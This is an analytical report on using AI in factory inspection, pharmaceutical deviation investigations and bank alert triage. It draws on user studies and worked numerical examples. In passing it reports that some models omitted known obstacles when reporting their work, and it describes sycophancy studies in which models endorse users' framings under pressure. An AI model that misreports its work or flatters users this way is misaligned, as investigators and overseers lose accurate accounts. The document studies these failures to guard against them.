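The AI was wrong on only five boards, passing two defective ones and rejecting three good ones. Between them, the workers with heatmaps saw these wrong outputs 130 times and overruled them 126 times. Those with the score alone saw them 110 times and overruled them 95 times. This is a real difference, but it amounts to about half a board per worker. The heatmap mostly reduced underreliance, since workers with the score alone wrongly overruled about 13 correct outputs each, compared with about three for those with heatmaps.

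Workers who saw only the AI's score made the results worse, because they corrected its errors on 2.2% of boards but added new ones on 6.3%. Workers with the heatmap improved the results, correcting errors on 2.4% of boards and adding them on 1.4%.

The AI had correctly flagged most of the defective boards that workers approved. Workers with heatmaps missed about 51 defective boards in total but accepted only four wrong AI outputs, so the AI had correctly flagged at least 47 of the boards they missed. Workers without heatmaps missed about 111, of which the AI had correctly flagged at least 96.

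The factory experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score alone helped or hindered these workers. Senoner and colleagues included such a group when they repeated the task online with 430 members of the public. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The score alone helped these people a lot, but they had no experience with the boards. The Siemens workers would presumably have done much better than 72.4% unaided, and perhaps better than 88.6%.

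### The same rates on 10,000 boards

Suppose a line produces 10,000 boards, of which 200 are defective and 9,800 are good. To convert the results, we need the share of good boards that each arrangement passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the defect detection rate, so the share is twice the balanced accuracy minus the detection rate:

- score alone: 2 × 88.6 − 82.0 = 95.2%, so workers reject 4.8% of good boards;
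- score and heatmap: 2 × 96.3 − 93.0 = 99.6%, so they reject 0.4%;
- AI alone: 2 × 95.6 − 92.9 = 98.3%, so it rejects 1.7%.

| | Missed defects | False rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers with score alone | 200 × 18.0% = 36 | 9,800 × 4.8% = 470 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 200 × 7.0% = 14 | 9,800 × 0.4% = 39 |
| AI alone | 200 × 7.1% = 14 | 9,800 × 1.7% = 167 |

The small numbers are rough estimates. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the 39 anywhere from about 25 to 54, and the AI's 167 is based on only three good boards that it rejected in the experiment.

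Compared with the AI alone, workers with heatmaps let through the same number of defects and save 128 good boards. At 4.9 seconds a board, the checking takes almost 14 hours, or a little over six minutes for each board saved. That is worth paying for if a board costs €200, but not if it costs €1. Without heatmaps, the factory would pay for the workers' time and get worse results than from the AI alone.

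All of this assumes that workers would behave the same way on a line where 2% of boards are defective as they did in an experiment where 14% were, and they may not. Someone who sees a defect once in 50 boards, instead of once in seven, expects fewer defects and may search less carefully. The warnings also become less reliable. In the experiment, 26 of the 29 boards the AI flagged (90%) were defective. On the 10,000-board line, the AI would flag about 353 boards, and only 186 of them (53%) would be defective. Workers who find that nearly half the warnings are false may start to dismiss them, and dismissed warnings already accounted for almost all the missed defects.

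If the detection rate with heatmaps fell from 93% to 80% for these reasons, workers would miss 40 defects instead of 14, and the AI alone would be much safer. Senoner and colleagues argue that the high defect share probably had little effect on their findings, since both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold on a line with fewer defects. The experiment also lasted only 35 minutes, so the result may not hold over an eight-hour shift.

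### Radiologists with the same kind of display

Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had lesions. The AI in this experiment was weaker, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, and found only five of the seven.

Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without them. The whole gain came from healthy patients' X-rays. Radiologists with heatmaps reported a lesion in about 23% of these, down from about 32% without (calculated as for the boards above). As at Siemens, those with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct outputs than those without (82.1% against 72.4%). But they overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%).

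That drop could be due to chance. The AI was wrong on five X-rays, so the drop amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and the paper reports no significance test for it. Still, there is no sign of the improvement seen at Siemens.

The two tasks differ in how easily a person can check a red patch. Good boards of one type look identical, so a worker can compare the patch with the reference image and usually tell within seconds whether it marks a defect. Healthy chests vary, and a radiologist has no reference image of the same patient without a lesion. A radiologist who sees a red patch over a faint shadow knows that the AI flagged the shadow, but still has to decide what the shadow is. The patch may then encourage the radiologist to agree with the AI more than it helps them check its result.

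### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A highlight can also draw attention away from a defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to find faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and participants had five seconds to decide. A simulated AI first indicated whether the mould was faulty. In half the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers placed some boxes on sound bars while the real fault was elsewhere, and tracked participants' eye movements.

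In the second and better controlled of their two experiments, with 30 participants, the results for faulty moulds that the AI had called faulty were:

| | Without box | With box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors when the box was on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Errors when the box was in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |

When the box was in the wrong place, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75%. Many seem to have checked the box, found no fault there and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. That would be sensible if false alarms were the only mistake the AI could make, but here it had correctly flagged the mould as faulty and marked the wrong place.

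A correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and a misplaced one added about 25. If these rates held, boxes would reduce errors overall unless more than 55% of them were misplaced. Few systems are that bad, but the average can hide serious harm on particular types of defect. If an AI usually finds scratches but misplaces the box for hairline cracks, workers will get better at finding scratches and worse at finding cracks. The more accurate the boxes are in general, the less reason workers have to search beyond them. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on cues that were usually reliable, and so made wrong decisions when a cue was occasionally wrong.

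The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and had much less time than the Siemens workers, who had about ten seconds per board and used half of it. Experienced inspectors with spare time might search further.

### When an explanation helps

A simple calculation accounts for much of this. A check is worth making if it saves more time than it takes, on average. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2.5% of boards and each error costs the factory as much as ten minutes (600 seconds) of a worker's time. A check that reveals 90% of errors then saves an average of 2.5% × 90% × 600 = 13.5 seconds per board. Searching the whole board for 20 seconds isn't worth it, but comparing one component with a reference image for three seconds is. By shortening the check, a heatmap can lead workers to inspect the board instead of guessing.

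If the worker can't tell from the object whether the AI is right, the check might reveal only 10% of errors. It then takes three seconds but saves only 1.5. A worker under time pressure will sensibly skip it, and the explanation will affect the decision only by making the AI seem more or less convincing. If the explanation points to the wrong place, a short check reveals nothing about the real defect and may replace a longer search that would have found it.

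So an explanation helps when the worker can check it quickly against the object and when the AI's errors tend to lie where the explanation points. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, broadly fits this. Saliency maps are heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. Some studies found benefits, but many found no effect or even harm. When the task was to judge the image, as in inspection, the benefits were usually confined to cases where the AI was right. The review also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's output.

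*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) describes an experiment in which explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was difficult. The calculation would predict this if checking a suggested route through a large maze is much quicker than finding one.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people saw heatmaps and other charts of how an AI had reached its outputs, including a circuit-board example, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The experiment didn't test whether they made better decisions. There is reason for caution, because in an earlier comparison people accepted far more wrong table entries after reading an AI's explanation than after reading the source.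 A written explanation could still be useful if it names something the inspector can check, such as "capacitor C12 appears to be reversed", whereas "the highlighted region strongly suggests a defect" adds nothing to the heatmap.

### Fewer looks at the Silverline factory

A more recent paper, *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026), describes a system on a working assembly line at Silverline, a maker of kitchen appliances in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of each cooker hood. When the AI finds a suspected defect, it marks the place on the operator's screen and sounds an alert. The operator checks the marked places and decides whether to accept the hood.

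The time to check each hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the company cut the number of operators at the station from three to one. Operators reported significantly less mental demand. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the component 82% fewer times, although the paper's summary describes the 82% as a fall in viewing time.

The AI was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the lit icons on the control panel for damage. Ünal and colleagues considered this acceptable for a pilot because the operator checks every place the AI flags. That check can correct false alarms but can't find defects the AI didn't flag.

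An AI whose errors are "mostly false alarms" can also miss a large share of defects when defects are rare. Suppose it judges 1,000 surfaces, 20 of them defective, and raises 145 false alarms and misses five defects. It is 85% accurate and 97% of its errors are false alarms, but it has missed a quarter of the defects. The paper doesn't report how many defects the Silverline system missed, or how many the three operators used to miss.

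At Silverline, fewer looks probably mean both less strain and less checking, because the designers wanted the AI to do the scanning and the operator to look only where it raised an alert. Less checking is dangerous unless the AI scans unflagged surfaces at least as well as tired people did. Lower mental demand isn't evidence that it does, since a person who has stopped searching also feels less strain.

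The chocolate experiment suggests that whether inspectors' remaining looks land on the defects is a better measure than the number of looks. Participants searched less with either a correctly placed or a misplaced box, but they looked at the fault more often when the box was correct (in 94% of trials instead of 74%) and less often when it was misplaced. Silverline could check where its inspectors look by having someone fully inspect a random sample of hoods that the AI had not flagged, or by planting known defects on such hoods.

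Several operators said they felt less engaged when the robots took over part of the task, and they were cautious about delegating quality decisions to the AI. The operators' average score on a questionnaire about readiness for new technology was 2.88 with the system and 3.18 without it. Ünal and colleagues treat acceptance as needing continued attention as operators get used to the system. But the AI is 85% accurate and its miss rate is unknown, so the operators' caution seems reasonable, and training them out of it could do harm.

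### Choices for the screen

The score needs its cut-off beside it, because "Flagged: 84, limit 90" is harder to misread than "84". It is less clear whether to add a confidence percentage. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while visual explanations brought no significant improvement. But Ha and colleagues ran an experiment with 500 people, most of whom had an AI that suggested relevant social media posts, and found that showing the AI's confidence changed neither their use of the suggestions nor their trust.

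Workers should probably also know how accurate the AI is on their own products. At Siemens, nobody told the workers that it was right on 195 of the 200 boards, and those who saw only its score overruled it far too often. One line of text stating its accuracy might therefore provide some of the heatmap's benefit, but the experiment didn't test this.

The highlight shouldn't cover what the worker needs to see. Müller and colleagues used boxes partly because a heatmap can hide the fault beneath it. A company that prefers heatmaps can let the worker switch the colours off, or show the plain photograph beside the coloured one.

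A company also has to decide how easily a worker can approve a flagged board. Almost all the missed defects at Siemens were on boards that the AI had flagged, so a second inspection before anyone releases a flagged board would be a good safeguard. It would add little work, since it would apply to at most 353 boards on the 10,000-board line. The second inspector should see the photograph and the reference image, but not the first worker's verdict.

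The hardest choice is whether workers should judge a board before seeing the score. Doing so keeps their judgement independent, and several studies give some support to it:

- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people where the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain where it was wrong. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this pattern.
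- In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered first and then saw the advice of an AI that was 85% accurate. Every worker improved, although none had been more accurate than the AI alone.
- *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that AI with visible reasoning worked best as a later quality check on experts' own scoring of sleep recordings. Even so, the experts typically didn't beat the AI alone at identifying individual events, and some accepted its false positives.
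- The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions an AI for detecting bleeding in the brain that performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

None of these studies tested the order on a production line. Judging first also adds almost 14 hours to the inspection of 10,000 boards if each unaided look takes five seconds. Workers who know the score is coming may click through the first judgement without much thought.

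A reasonable compromise is to hide the score and heatmap on a random 5% of boards until the inspector has made a first judgement. Inspecting a sample of 500 boards this way would take about 40 minutes. The company would learn how well its inspectors do without AI, which the Siemens experiment couldn't show, and whether their unaided performance is getting worse. But if 2% of boards are defective, the sample would contain only about ten defects, so the company would need many such samples, or some planted defects, to measure the detection rate well. If the first judgements catch defects that the AI misses, the company can extend the practice to the products where this happens most.

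A factory should be careful about who can see how inspectors use the AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers gained less from the AI when others could see how much they relied on it. About a quarter of those who would otherwise have outperformed the AI when using its help no longer did. An inspector who expects a supervisor to count every changed answer has a reason to keep a wrong one.

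## Using language models in investigations and quality documents

An inspector decides whether a product is faulty, but an investigator has to find out why, and the answer may not be in any record. Language models can do much of the reading and drafting in an investigation, but they can also write a convincing report that names the wrong cause. The EU's draft annex would bar them from critical uses, and since the Purolea case the FDA has said that the quality unit must clear anything an AI agent produces.

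### A failed dissolution test

A dissolution test measures how quickly a tablet releases its drug. The laboratory stirs tablets in warm liquid and measures how much of the drug has dissolved after a set time. In this invented case, the limit is an average of at least 80% after 30 minutes, though real limits also cover individual tablets. Batch 118 averages 71%, while the previous 20 batches all averaged between 86% and 93%.

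*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Staff record the deviation, classify its severity, contain the problem and look for the root cause. They then propose a CAPA, designated people approve it, and staff check that it worked before closing the case. Whoever investigates the deviation is not allowed to approve the CAPA.

A language model can draft the first report from the analyst's notes and suggest a severity class. The investigator has to check the figures against the laboratory's data and decide the class, because the wording of a report can mislead a model, as it did at Bhandari's client.

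Containment means stopping other affected tablets from leaving the plant. The company quarantines batch 118 and looks for batches that share its materials or equipment. A database query on lot numbers finds these batches more reliably than a language model, though a model can search handwritten or free-text logs for events that nobody assigned a code. The investigator must establish that the list of batches is complete. Here it includes batch 119, which contains the same new lot of magnesium stearate, a lubricant that stops tablets sticking to the press.

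The laboratory also checks its own work. A model can collect the service history of the test equipment and that day's other results, but the investigator has to establish whether an error occurred. If the investigator finds no error, the company can't discard the failing result and keep testing tablets until the average passes.

Meanwhile, the investigator has a theory. Magnesium stearate repels water, so mixing it for too long can coat the drug particles and slow their release. The blender log shows that the final mixing took 12 minutes instead of 5, because the operator had left to deal with an alarm. The model can build a timeline from the logs, find past dissolution failures and list causes that compete with this one:

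| Possible cause | What the records show | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Over-mixing | Final mixing took 12 minutes instead of 5 | Trial batches mixed for 5 and 12 minutes |
| New lot of lubricant | Batch 118 was the first to contain it | Batch 119, with the same lot and 5 minutes of mixing |
| Too much force on the press | Force rose by 15% halfway through the run | Separate tests of tablets from each half |
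| Laboratory fault | A technician serviced the test bath the day before | Other batches from the same bath that day |

Other batches pass in the same bath, and tablets from both halves of the run dissolve equally slowly. Batch 119 fails too. To separate the remaining causes, the company makes several small trial batches of each kind and averages the results:

| | 5 minutes of mixing | 12 minutes of mixing |
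|---|---:|---:|
| Old lot of lubricant | 90% | 84% |
| New lot of lubricant | 74% | 70% |

The new lot is the main cause. It lowers the result by 14 to 16 percentage points, while the extra mixing lowers it by 4 to 6. Tablets made with the new lot fail even after 5 minutes of mixing, though tablets made with the old lot pass even after 12. The new lot is a much finer powder, so the same weight covers more surface.

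If the investigator had accepted the first theory, a model could have drafted a CAPA to retrain the operator and put a timer on the blender. Both may be worth doing, but the next batch with the fine powder would still have failed. The CAPA also needs a limit on the lubricant's particle size and a test of each new lot. A model can draft the plan and find the procedures it affects, but the investigator must show that the plan addresses the demonstrated cause.

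Somebody later has to check whether a change worked. If one batch in 20 failed before the change, ten good batches in a row would happen about 60% of the time without any improvement. A language model that summarises those ten batches as proof of success would overstate the evidence.

### Finding related cases and determining a cause

Drapeau distinguishes using a model to retrieve and summarise closed deviations that may be related, for a person to investigate, from using the same model on the same records to determine the probable root cause. He argues that success at the first task is no evidence of ability at the second. In batch 118, for example, the cause would still be the lubricant even if the archive contained six past dissolution failures that investigators had correctly blamed on over-mixing.

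Retrieval is fairly easy to test. Experts can search the archive for cases related to, say, 50 past deviations, then count how many of those cases the model finds and check how accurately it summarises them. The investigator can also open each case the model finds and check the model's output against it.

To test whether a model can determine causes, a company needs cases where it knows the true cause, ideally from an experiment like the one above. The model should see only what the investigators had at the start, because later documents may reveal the cause. Cases with a known cause are scarce, so a test may give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model gets 30 out of 40 right, its true accuracy could be from about 59% to 87%.

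The conclusions in closed investigations are a poor standard for testing a model. Mayer-Negm (2025) interviewed six senior quality professionals from five pharmaceutical organisations between March and May 2025 for *It's not the AI,… it's the way you use it*. They described root-cause analysis as often superficial and heavily reliant on "human error", and said that deadlines pushed teams to close cases quickly. If a company treats those conclusions as correct answers, a model that always gives human error as the cause may score well.

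A language model's reasoning needs testing as well as its answer. A model that identifies the new lot as the cause only because past reports often blame new lots would be right about batch 118 but wrong about the next unusual case. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) examines both the reasoning and the answers of language models that diagnose failures in cloud computing.

Tests in industry have been small. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) tried language models on two real failures from the nightly tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Practitioners rated reports from a single AI agent and from a coordinated group of agents on correctness, reasoning, usefulness and other qualities. Neither was consistently better, and the single agent was faster and cheaper, which is a reason to begin with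 the simpler system. But the study covered only two failures and didn't compare the AI with engineers working alone, so it can't show whether the AI improved the diagnosis.

### What the model should put in its answer

The model should put facts and inferences in separate parts of its answer. Suppose the log shows that the final mixing took 12 minutes, when the procedure requires 5, and the model infers that the longer mixing slowed dissolution. If the draft report says "the extended mixing caused the failure", the inference looks as certain as the log entry, and a busy approver may not notice the difference.

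Each fact should come with the passage that supports it, since people in the citation experiments often trusted references without opening them. An inference should come with the facts it depends on and anything in the record that counts against it.

The rival causes are useful only if they predict different results. Over-mixing and the new lot both explain why batch 118 failed, so further evidence of its low result can't distinguish between them, but the result from batch 119 can. Suppose the investigator initially considers the two causes equally likely, and batch 119 had a 90% chance of failing if the lot was the cause and a 5% chance if over-mixing was. Its failure makes the odds 18 to 1 in favour of the lot. A model helps more by proposing this comparison on the first day than by writing three fluent pages about mixing.

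The model should also report any information it couldn't find. If it writes "There is no humidity record for the blending room on that day", the investigator knows to look elsewhere or to treat humidity as an open possibility. But a model might not mention that a search failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The list of systems searched should therefore come from the software's logs.

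### Devil's advocates and agreeable models

Mayer-Negm, who heads quality operations at a Boehringer Ingelheim company in Vienna, proposes using language models as devil's advocates. The people she interviewed did not consider the models fit to determine causes or CAPAs on their own, but saw more promise in having a model suggest other explanations and expose biases, especially where company politics or culture makes this hard for staff. For example, a junior investigator may hesitate to write that the production schedule left one operator watching two machines, but can more easily follow up that possibility if the model has already listed it.

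Mayer-Negm recommends starting with low-risk work, such as drafting text for minor deviations. The proposal is sensible, but the six interviews only show what some experienced people would like to have. They did not test whether a devil's advocate improves investigations, and it could make some worse, because a model instructed to object will also object to correct theories. If investigators' first theories are right 70% of the time, the objections will reduce errors only if the share of wrong theories they correct is more than 2.3 times the share of right theories they overturn.

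By default, models tend to have the opposite fault, sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) labels a response sycophantic if it uncritically endorses the user's belief or framing when it should give an independent or balanced assessment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews several ways of measuring this, including SYCON Bench, a 2025 test of how quickly and how often models change position under sustained pressure from a user. The review also describes research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

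In tests of six models on three datasets, *SWAY* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when the user was more firmly committed to a view, and that commands triggered sycophancy most consistently. "Write up over-mixing as the root cause" is therefore a riskier prompt for an investigator to use than "What could explain this result?" Telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired, and prompting it to reason through a counterfactual worked better. For batch 118, that might mean asking what the model would conclude if the investigator had blamed the lubricant instead.

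Challenging the model afterwards isn't a good check either. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how a user's opinion affects the computation inside a model. A small set of components carries the stated opinion forward early on, and this then biases which answer the model retrieves. Disabling these components reduced sycophancy substantially and hardly changed factual accuracy. A challenge that adds no information, such as "Are you sure?", worked through different components, which suppressed the original correct answer in favour of a new one. An investigator who sees the model change its answer after such a challenge has therefore learned very little about the tablets.

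Measuring agreement alone is less suitable for investigations, because an investigator's theory is often right and the model should then agree with it. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses 4,950 prompts in which users give an opinion and invite agreement, and scores how far the model agrees, which is reasonable for matters of opinion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SycoDrift, a test that also labels whether the user's claim is valid, which is closer to what a company needs.

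A company can run a similar test on its own closed cases by giving the model each set of records three times, once with no theory, once with the investigator's theory, and once with a rival theory. Suppose the model ranks over-mixing first in 40% of cases when nobody suggests a cause, in 75% when the investigator suggests over-mixing, and in 15% when the investigator suggests something else. Much of the model's agreement with the investigator would then come from the prompt. The simplest precaution is for the investigator to write down a theory, get the model's list of causes without showing it that theory, and then compare the two.

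A question can also contain a false assumption. BullshitBench consists of 100 plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, such as how a change from tabs to spaces in program code will affect customer retention. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, to about 35%. Anthropic's models did best. These results are from April, and newer models may do better, but they suggest that it would be useful to test an investigation tool with a similar question, such as how much the new tablet press contributed to the failure when the plant has no new press.

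### What the guessing rates measure

A model may guess when the records don't contain the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recall facts in fields such as health, law and engineering, and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. In October 2026, its "hallucination rate" was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

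This doesn't mean that Astra was wrong 59% of the time. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Questions that the model got right don't enter the calculation at all. Three invented models show the difference, each with 1,000 questions and no partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
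|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 680 | 300 | 950 |
| Wrong | 160 | 70 | 30 |
| Declined to answer | 160 | 630 | 20 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 19% | 19% | 3% |

Model C has the highest hallucination rate but makes the fewest errors. Models A and B are equally likely to be wrong when they answer, but their hallucination rates are very different because B answers less often. An investigator should therefore ask for the figure in the last row as well as the hallucination rate.

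The rate is still relevant, because an investigation raises many questions that the file can't answer. But a model that guesses at facts from memory may behave differently when given a batch record. A company can test this by removing the blender log from a file and asking the model how long the mixing took. The model should answer that the file doesn't contain this information.

Models guess partly because of how developers score them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty. A quality department can create the same incentive by choosing the model that fills in the most fields of a deviation form. If a wrong entry does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and a blank does neither, the model should fill in a field only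 when the entry is at least 90% likely to be right.

### Checks before and after the model

In *Transforming Pharmaceutical Quality with GAMP® AI Guardrails*, Stoop and Walia (2026) propose automatic checks for AI in root-cause and CAPA work. Their design applies the principles of the AI guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), whose magazine published the article.

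Before the model analyses anything, the system gives each data source a score out of 100. Reliability makes up 35% of the score, relevance 30%, representativeness 20% and the amount of data 15%. If the score for a deviation is below 60, the system turns the AI off and people investigate by hand. The system also multiplies three ratings, each from 1 to 10, for how severe the problem is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The data score and this product together determine how much human review the case gets.

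In the article's example, an inspection finds visible particles in a batch of a sterile injectable. Six data sources score between 78 and 95, averaging 88. The risk ratings multiply to 60 (10 × 3 × 2), which would put the case in the second-highest category, but the danger to patients alone moves it to the highest. An expert must then confirm every hypothesis from the AI before the investigation proceeds.

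After the model answers, the system checks that each factual claim links to an approved or published document and that any proposed CAPA complies with the regulations. It also checks for confidential information, an unprofessional tone and a confidence score below the minimum, which is 90% for the most serious cases. The system sends answers that fail these checks to a person.

Many of these checks are easy to run and worth having, but the scoring can hide a serious problem. If the equipment for the dissolution test is overdue for calibration but its data are otherwise perfect, the published formula deducts a quarter of the reliability points and still gives a score of 91, above the minimum of 90 that the design sets for the most serious deviations. A lapsed calibration should stop the analysis until somebody resolves it, whatever the average score. The design's own example scores 88, below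 that minimum, yet the AI still goes on to a preliminary analysis.

The citation check could also block useful suggestions. Suppose six approved investigations blame operators for slow dissolution, and no document mentions that a finer lubricant might be responsible. The model could cite all six investigations for "operator error", but a strict check would block the more useful suggestion about the lubricant. The system should require citations for facts and allow new hypotheses if the model labels them as such.

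Stoop and Walia argue that a company can validate these checks instead of the model's endless possible outputs. That works for things a program can test, such as whether a link opens or a CAPA omits a mandatory step. Trial batches are needed to test whether the new lot slowed dissolution. The article reports no results from using the design, but it lists outcomes to monitor, including whether root causes are accurate and whether CAPAs prevent recurrence.

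### Four obstacles to validating a language model

Drapeau identifies four controls in the draft EU annex that would be hard to apply to language models even if regulators allowed their use.

**Independent test data.** The annex requires test data that played no part in training, but a company can't inspect a supplier's training text. A model might recognise a published case of slow dissolution and repeat the known answer. Unpublished deviations from the company's own archive are a better test, particularly if they happened after the model's training data ended and the company has never sent them to the supplier. Comparing the model's results on published and private cases can also reveal whether it is repeating known answers. Artificial Analysis compared results on its own published and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points on a scale from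 −100 to 100. That is reassuring about its test, but doesn't show whether a model has memorised a textbook pharmaceutical case.

**Explanations.** For simpler models, established methods can estimate how much each input contributed to an output. A language model asked to explain its answer generates more text, which may not describe the computation behind that answer. Drapeau warns that a plausible account can be worse than none if it creates unwarranted confidence. The investigator should check the explanation as a set of claims about the tablets, not as a record of how the model worked. The company can learn more by changing the input. If the model still gives over-mixing as the cause after someone changes the mixing time in a copy of the file to 5 minutes, it did not base that answer on the blender log.

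**Confidence.** A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a false sentence can consist of very probable words. A 90% threshold, as in the ISPE design, therefore means little until the company has calibrated the scores. It can do this for narrow tasks with hundreds of known answers, such as extracting mixing times. It usually can't for root causes, so the better safeguard is to require a test that could prove the proposed cause wrong. Asking the model the same question several times will expose unstable answers, but not errors it repeats every time.

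**Control of the model.** A supplier can change a model that it hosts, or the instructions and filters around it, without the manufacturer noticing. Versions can differ greatly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% in November, which looks like a partial reversal, although Artificial Analysis had removed easy questions from the test in between. A manufacturer can ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires advance notice of changes, and can run the same set of test cases on a schedule and before every upgrade. It could also run a model on its own computers, which gives it full control of changes but may mean accepting a weaker model.

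### Time saved and investigations improved

The most relevant figures come from a small pilot with older kinds of AI. In *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation*, Manaliben Amin (2026) added AI to a commercial system for documenting software validation. In one project, the AI matched about 650 software requirements to tests, and in another it classified 120 past deviations by severity. It used text matching and decision trees and did not generate reports. Both projects ran in a test environment separate from live records.

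The average cycle of writing, review and approval was 32% shorter with the AI than without it (95% confidence interval 25 to 38%; 12 cycles in each group). Experts accepted the AI's top suggestion for a test in 63% of cases, edited it in 28% and rejected it in 9%. Their classifications of deviations matched the quality department's consensus 90% of the time with the AI and 82% without it, a difference of about ten records in 120.

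These results are encouraging for sorting and matching, but classifying severity is much easier than finding a root cause. The consensus might also be wrong. When Amin hid the AI's reasons, experts accepted 11 percentage points fewer of its suggestions. The paper treats this as a benefit of showing reasons, but it doesn't report whether the extra suggestions experts accepted were right.

The evidence for larger claims is weaker. Stoop and Walia mention a reduction of nearly 70% in diagnostic time, but the figure comes from other fields. In Anderson, *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation*, a panellist from the medicines manufacturer Amneal says that AI can find trends in minutes or hours where people would have to read hundreds or thousands of pages, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement. In a poll of the panel's audience, only 16% said their organisation used AI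 or automation in GMP documents with formal governance and human review, so few companies can yet supply better data.

A manufacturer could test whether a language model improves investigations by randomly assigning suitable minor deviations to be investigated with or without one. It should count the hours spent checking drafts as well as writing them, and have experts who don't know which cases used AI judge whether the evidence supports the stated cause. Closing cases sooner is a poor measure of success by itself, because blaming the operator for batch 118 would have been the fastest way to close that case.

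## Sorting alerts and reports in compliance work

Unlike a circuit-board inspector, who looks at every board and whose verdicts can be checked by a retest, compliance staff rarely get to review every case or find out whether they judged one correctly. They work from a long queue in which very few cases are real, and if it is too long to finish in a working day, nobody reads the cases at the bottom.

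An AI that sorts a queue of alerts makes part of the decision, even if a person signs off on every opened case. Suppose analysts have time to review only the top 300 of a day's 1,000 alerts. No one will open an alert that the model ranks 850th, so the model has in effect closed it. Careful review of the first 300 provides no evidence about the other 700.

### Alerts at a bank

Banks have to watch for money laundering, which means hiding the criminal origin of money, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Many of their monitoring systems use fixed rules, such as raising an alert when a new account receives a large sum and forwards it within a day. An analyst then decides whether the alert has an innocent explanation, needs a deeper investigation or should go to the authorities, a step that *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) calls triage. Most alerts are false. *Anti-Money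 Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites false alert rates of 95 to 98%.

The AI usually scores each alert. A bank can use the scores to order the queue or to close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank that tried both, and interviewed its staff in 2020 and 2021. The bank used between 70 and 100 rules to raise alerts, and a model scored the alerts from some of the simpler rules.

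In one design, the bank closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which reduced the investigators' workload by about 20%. Investigators never saw these alerts, though a dedicated team checked them. In the other design, investigators saw each alert with a high, medium or low rating and made every decision themselves.

The second design may be less safe than it looks. One investigator said that "knowing about this scale absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Gerlings and Constantiou warn that investigators may put less effort into alerts with low scores, and so could sign them off without investigating them much. Automatic closure at least makes it clear that no investigator read the alert.

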